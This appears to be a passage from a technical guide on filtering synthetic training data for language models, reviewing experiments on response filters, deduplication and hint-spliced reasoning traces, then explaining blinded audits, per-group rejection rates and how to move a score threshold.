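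Every filter did worse on mathematics than selecting a random half of the data. Keeping only the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked correct lowered the score by 1.6 points compared with random selection. GPT-4o-mini is weaker at reasoning than DeepSeek-R1, so it may have rejected correct answers to the hardest problems.

Choosing which questions to answer helped much more. For code, selecting difficult questions raised the average from 39.7 for random questions to 43.0. For mathematics, selecting questions that drew long answers from another model raised the average from 35.2 to 41.9.

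The researchers also compared exact deduplication of the questions with fuzzy deduplication, which removed questions whose character-level similarity to another question exceeded a threshold. Each cell gives the average score with four answers per question, followed by the average score with 16.

| Data | Exact | None | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 41.3 / 40.6 | 41.2 / 41.3 | 41.2 / 41.2 |
| Mathematics | 39.2 / 40.1 | 37.7 / 36.5 | 38.8 / 36.0 |
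| Science | 35.8 / 36.2 | 35.8 / 35.7 | 34.9 / 36.1 |

The appendix concludes that exact deduplication or none was better than fuzzy deduplication, but the main text reports no clear trend for science. The clearest difference is on mathematics, where, with one answer per question, exact deduplication scored 41.7, no deduplication 38.3 and fuzzy deduplication 37.4. Fuzzy deduplication may remove useful mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers. The differences on code and science are mostly too small to interpret. The experiment compared only the deduplication of questions, so it provides little evidence about removing near-identical responses.

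### Filtering generated questions about images

In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025) found that filtering helped. They identified image questions that the open model LLaVA answered wrongly and had GPT-4o write new examples targeting the same weaknesses. For some datasets, an image generator made new pictures to match. GPT-4o then rated each example's correctness from 1 to 3, and the researchers kept only those rated 3.

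They added the examples to about 625,000 real ones and trained LLaVA again. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on two benchmarks, OK-VQA and ScienceQA:

| Generated examples added | OK-VQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| Lowest-rated only | 57.5 | – |
| Unfiltered | 58.8 | 72.2 |
| Filtered | 63.3 | 73.0 |

Filtering raised the OK-VQA score by either 4.5 or 2.7 points, because the paper's text gives the score with filtering as 63.3 but its main results table gives 61.5. The gain on ScienceQA was 0.8 points. The filter removed 29 percent of the examples for both benchmarks, so the rejection rate alone doesn't predict the gain.

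Training on the rejected examples had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the ratings distinguished useful examples from useless ones. The experiment did not include a separate random sample, but the unfiltered set served the same purpose if it had as many examples as the filtered one.

### Two filters with different effects

An overall average can hide what a filter changes. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to olympiad problems while a tutor model compared the first model's progress with a reference solution. When the first model got stuck, the program cut its reasoning back to the last useful step, inserted a hint and let it continue. This produced 2,130 accepted reasoning traces.

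The researchers then applied two filters based on the log of how each trace was made. The first removed 121 traces with faults introduced by the process, mostly damage from an automatic shortening step. The second removed another 219 in which the tutor had given its strongest hints without any progress. They predicted that the first filter would improve the best solutions and the second would help the trained model finish its answers.

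| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score (out of 7) | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Without faulty traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without over-hinted traces | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

Removing the faulty traces raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, and the number of very good proofs in 1,440 attempts (32 at each of 45 problems). Removing the over-hinted traces changed these scores little, but the number of attempts that ended without intervention rose from 820 to 927.

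The mean proof score fell with each filter, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have rejected both filters. The gain in very good proofs is uncertain, though, because the 41 very good proofs came from only six problems and the 25 from five. A single problem could account for much of the difference.

The study also compared training on all 2,500 of the writer's unaided traces with training on only the 768 that solved the problem. The mean proof score was 0.97 with all the traces and 1.04 with the successful ones, and AIME accuracy was 60.6 and 59.9 percent, respectively. Discarding more than two thirds of the data made little difference to either score.

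### Why the results differ

How much filtering helps probably depends partly on how many defects the pool contains. A filter has less to remove when the responses come from a strong generator such as DeepSeek-R1. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its gains over training on all the data were largest for noisier pools, at 4.89 and 3.29 points for two models. Filtering also helped Skywork-Reward-V2, whose public preference labels were often wrong, but the gains in the CuratorKIT experiment were small.

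The amount of data lost also matters. The terminal filters removed 60 and 68 percent of the attempts, while the hint filters removed 6 percent and then another 10. Losing data does more harm when extra examples are still improving the model. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), the score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench rose from 28 with 8,000 verified attempts to 32 with 32,000 and 35 with all 50,000. A developer who can easily generate more responses can replace the rejected ones.

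How useful a rejected response would be for training depends on the task. A short answer to a question about an image is useless if it is wrong, but a failed terminal session may contain 20 sensible commands and one mistake, so rejecting it discards mostly good training data. Whether keeping such sessions helps also depends on the model being trained, as the conflicting results on failed attempts show.

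The filters also differ in accuracy. The verifier for scientific software compared programs with the real software, while the Nvidia study relied on tests that a model had written. None of these experiments varied one factor at a time, so a developer can't reliably predict the result for a new pool without training a model on it.

### Auditing the rejected responses by hand

Training runs show whether a filter helps, but not which mistakes it makes. To find those mistakes, the developer draws 200 responses at random from those the filter rejected and 200 from those it kept, then mixes the two samples. People label the responses without seeing the filter's decisions, as when checking an LLM judge.

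If 30 of the 200 rejected responses are good, the estimate is 15 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.049,

or about 5 points. If the filter rejected 40,000 responses, it probably discarded between 4,000 and 8,000 good ones. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

Whether 15 percent is too high depends on how many good responses the filter kept. If 90 percent of the 60,000 kept responses are good, the filter kept 54,000 good responses and lost about 6,000, so its recall is about 90 percent. If it had kept only 6,000 good responses, the same loss would be about half of all the good responses.

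A blinded audit of this kind tested the verifier for scientific software. People judged 200 outputs, 100 valid and 100 invalid, and the verifier was wrong on 2 percent of each group. With 100 outputs per group, the true error rates could be as high as 7 percent. The audit can't give the verifier's precision, because that depends on the share of valid outputs in the pool being filtered, and the audit sample was split evenly.

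### Rejection rates by topic, difficulty and language

A filter can remove most of one group of examples even when the average looks acceptable. The *Dockerized Environments* study also trained models on equal-sized datasets that each lacked one type of task. All of them did worse than a model trained on every type, so losing one type can hurt performance even if the developer replaces the lost examples with others.

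The developer should calculate the rejection rate for each topic, level of difficulty and language, as well as the share of prompts in each group that have no responses left. A high rejection rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because generators make more errors on hard prompts. Labelling rejected responses from each group shows the difference, as in this hypothetical example:

| Group | Rejection rate | Good responses among 100 rejected |
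|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts in English | 15% | 12 |
| Hard prompts in English | 45% | 10 |
| Easy prompts in Swahili | 45% | 55 |

The filter is working as intended on hard English prompts, where nearly all the rejected responses are bad. To keep more of these prompts in the data, the developer should generate more responses to them or use a stronger generator. Lowering the threshold would mostly let in bad responses. On Swahili prompts, over half of the rejected responses are good, so the problem is the filter.

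### Moving a threshold

To choose a new threshold, the developer labels responses on both sides of the current one and groups them by score. Suppose the current threshold is 0.8:

| Score | Share of good responses |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 88% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 76% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 52% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 30% |

Let b be the benefit of training on a good response, c the harm from a bad one, and p the share of good responses in a score band. Keeping the band helps on average if p·b > (1 − p)·c, which means

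p > c / (b + c).

If a bad response harms the model twice as much as a good one helps it, more than two thirds of the band needs to be good, and the threshold should fall to 0.7. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold should fall to 0.6. The developer rarely knows the ratio of harm to benefit in advance, but can train models with thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and compare them. If the bands above the current threshold contain too many bad responses, the same calculation gives a higher threshold.

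Setting a separate threshold for one group, such as Swahili responses, requires a labelled sample from that group. If the share of good responses is about the same at every score, the score doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones in that group, so no threshold will help and the developer needs a different reward model or judge. A filter that gives only a yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to rewrite the rule or the judge's criteria.

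After any change, people should label a fresh sample, because the developer chose the new threshold to suit the old sample. The developer should then repeat the training comparison with a new random sample the same size as the new filtered set.
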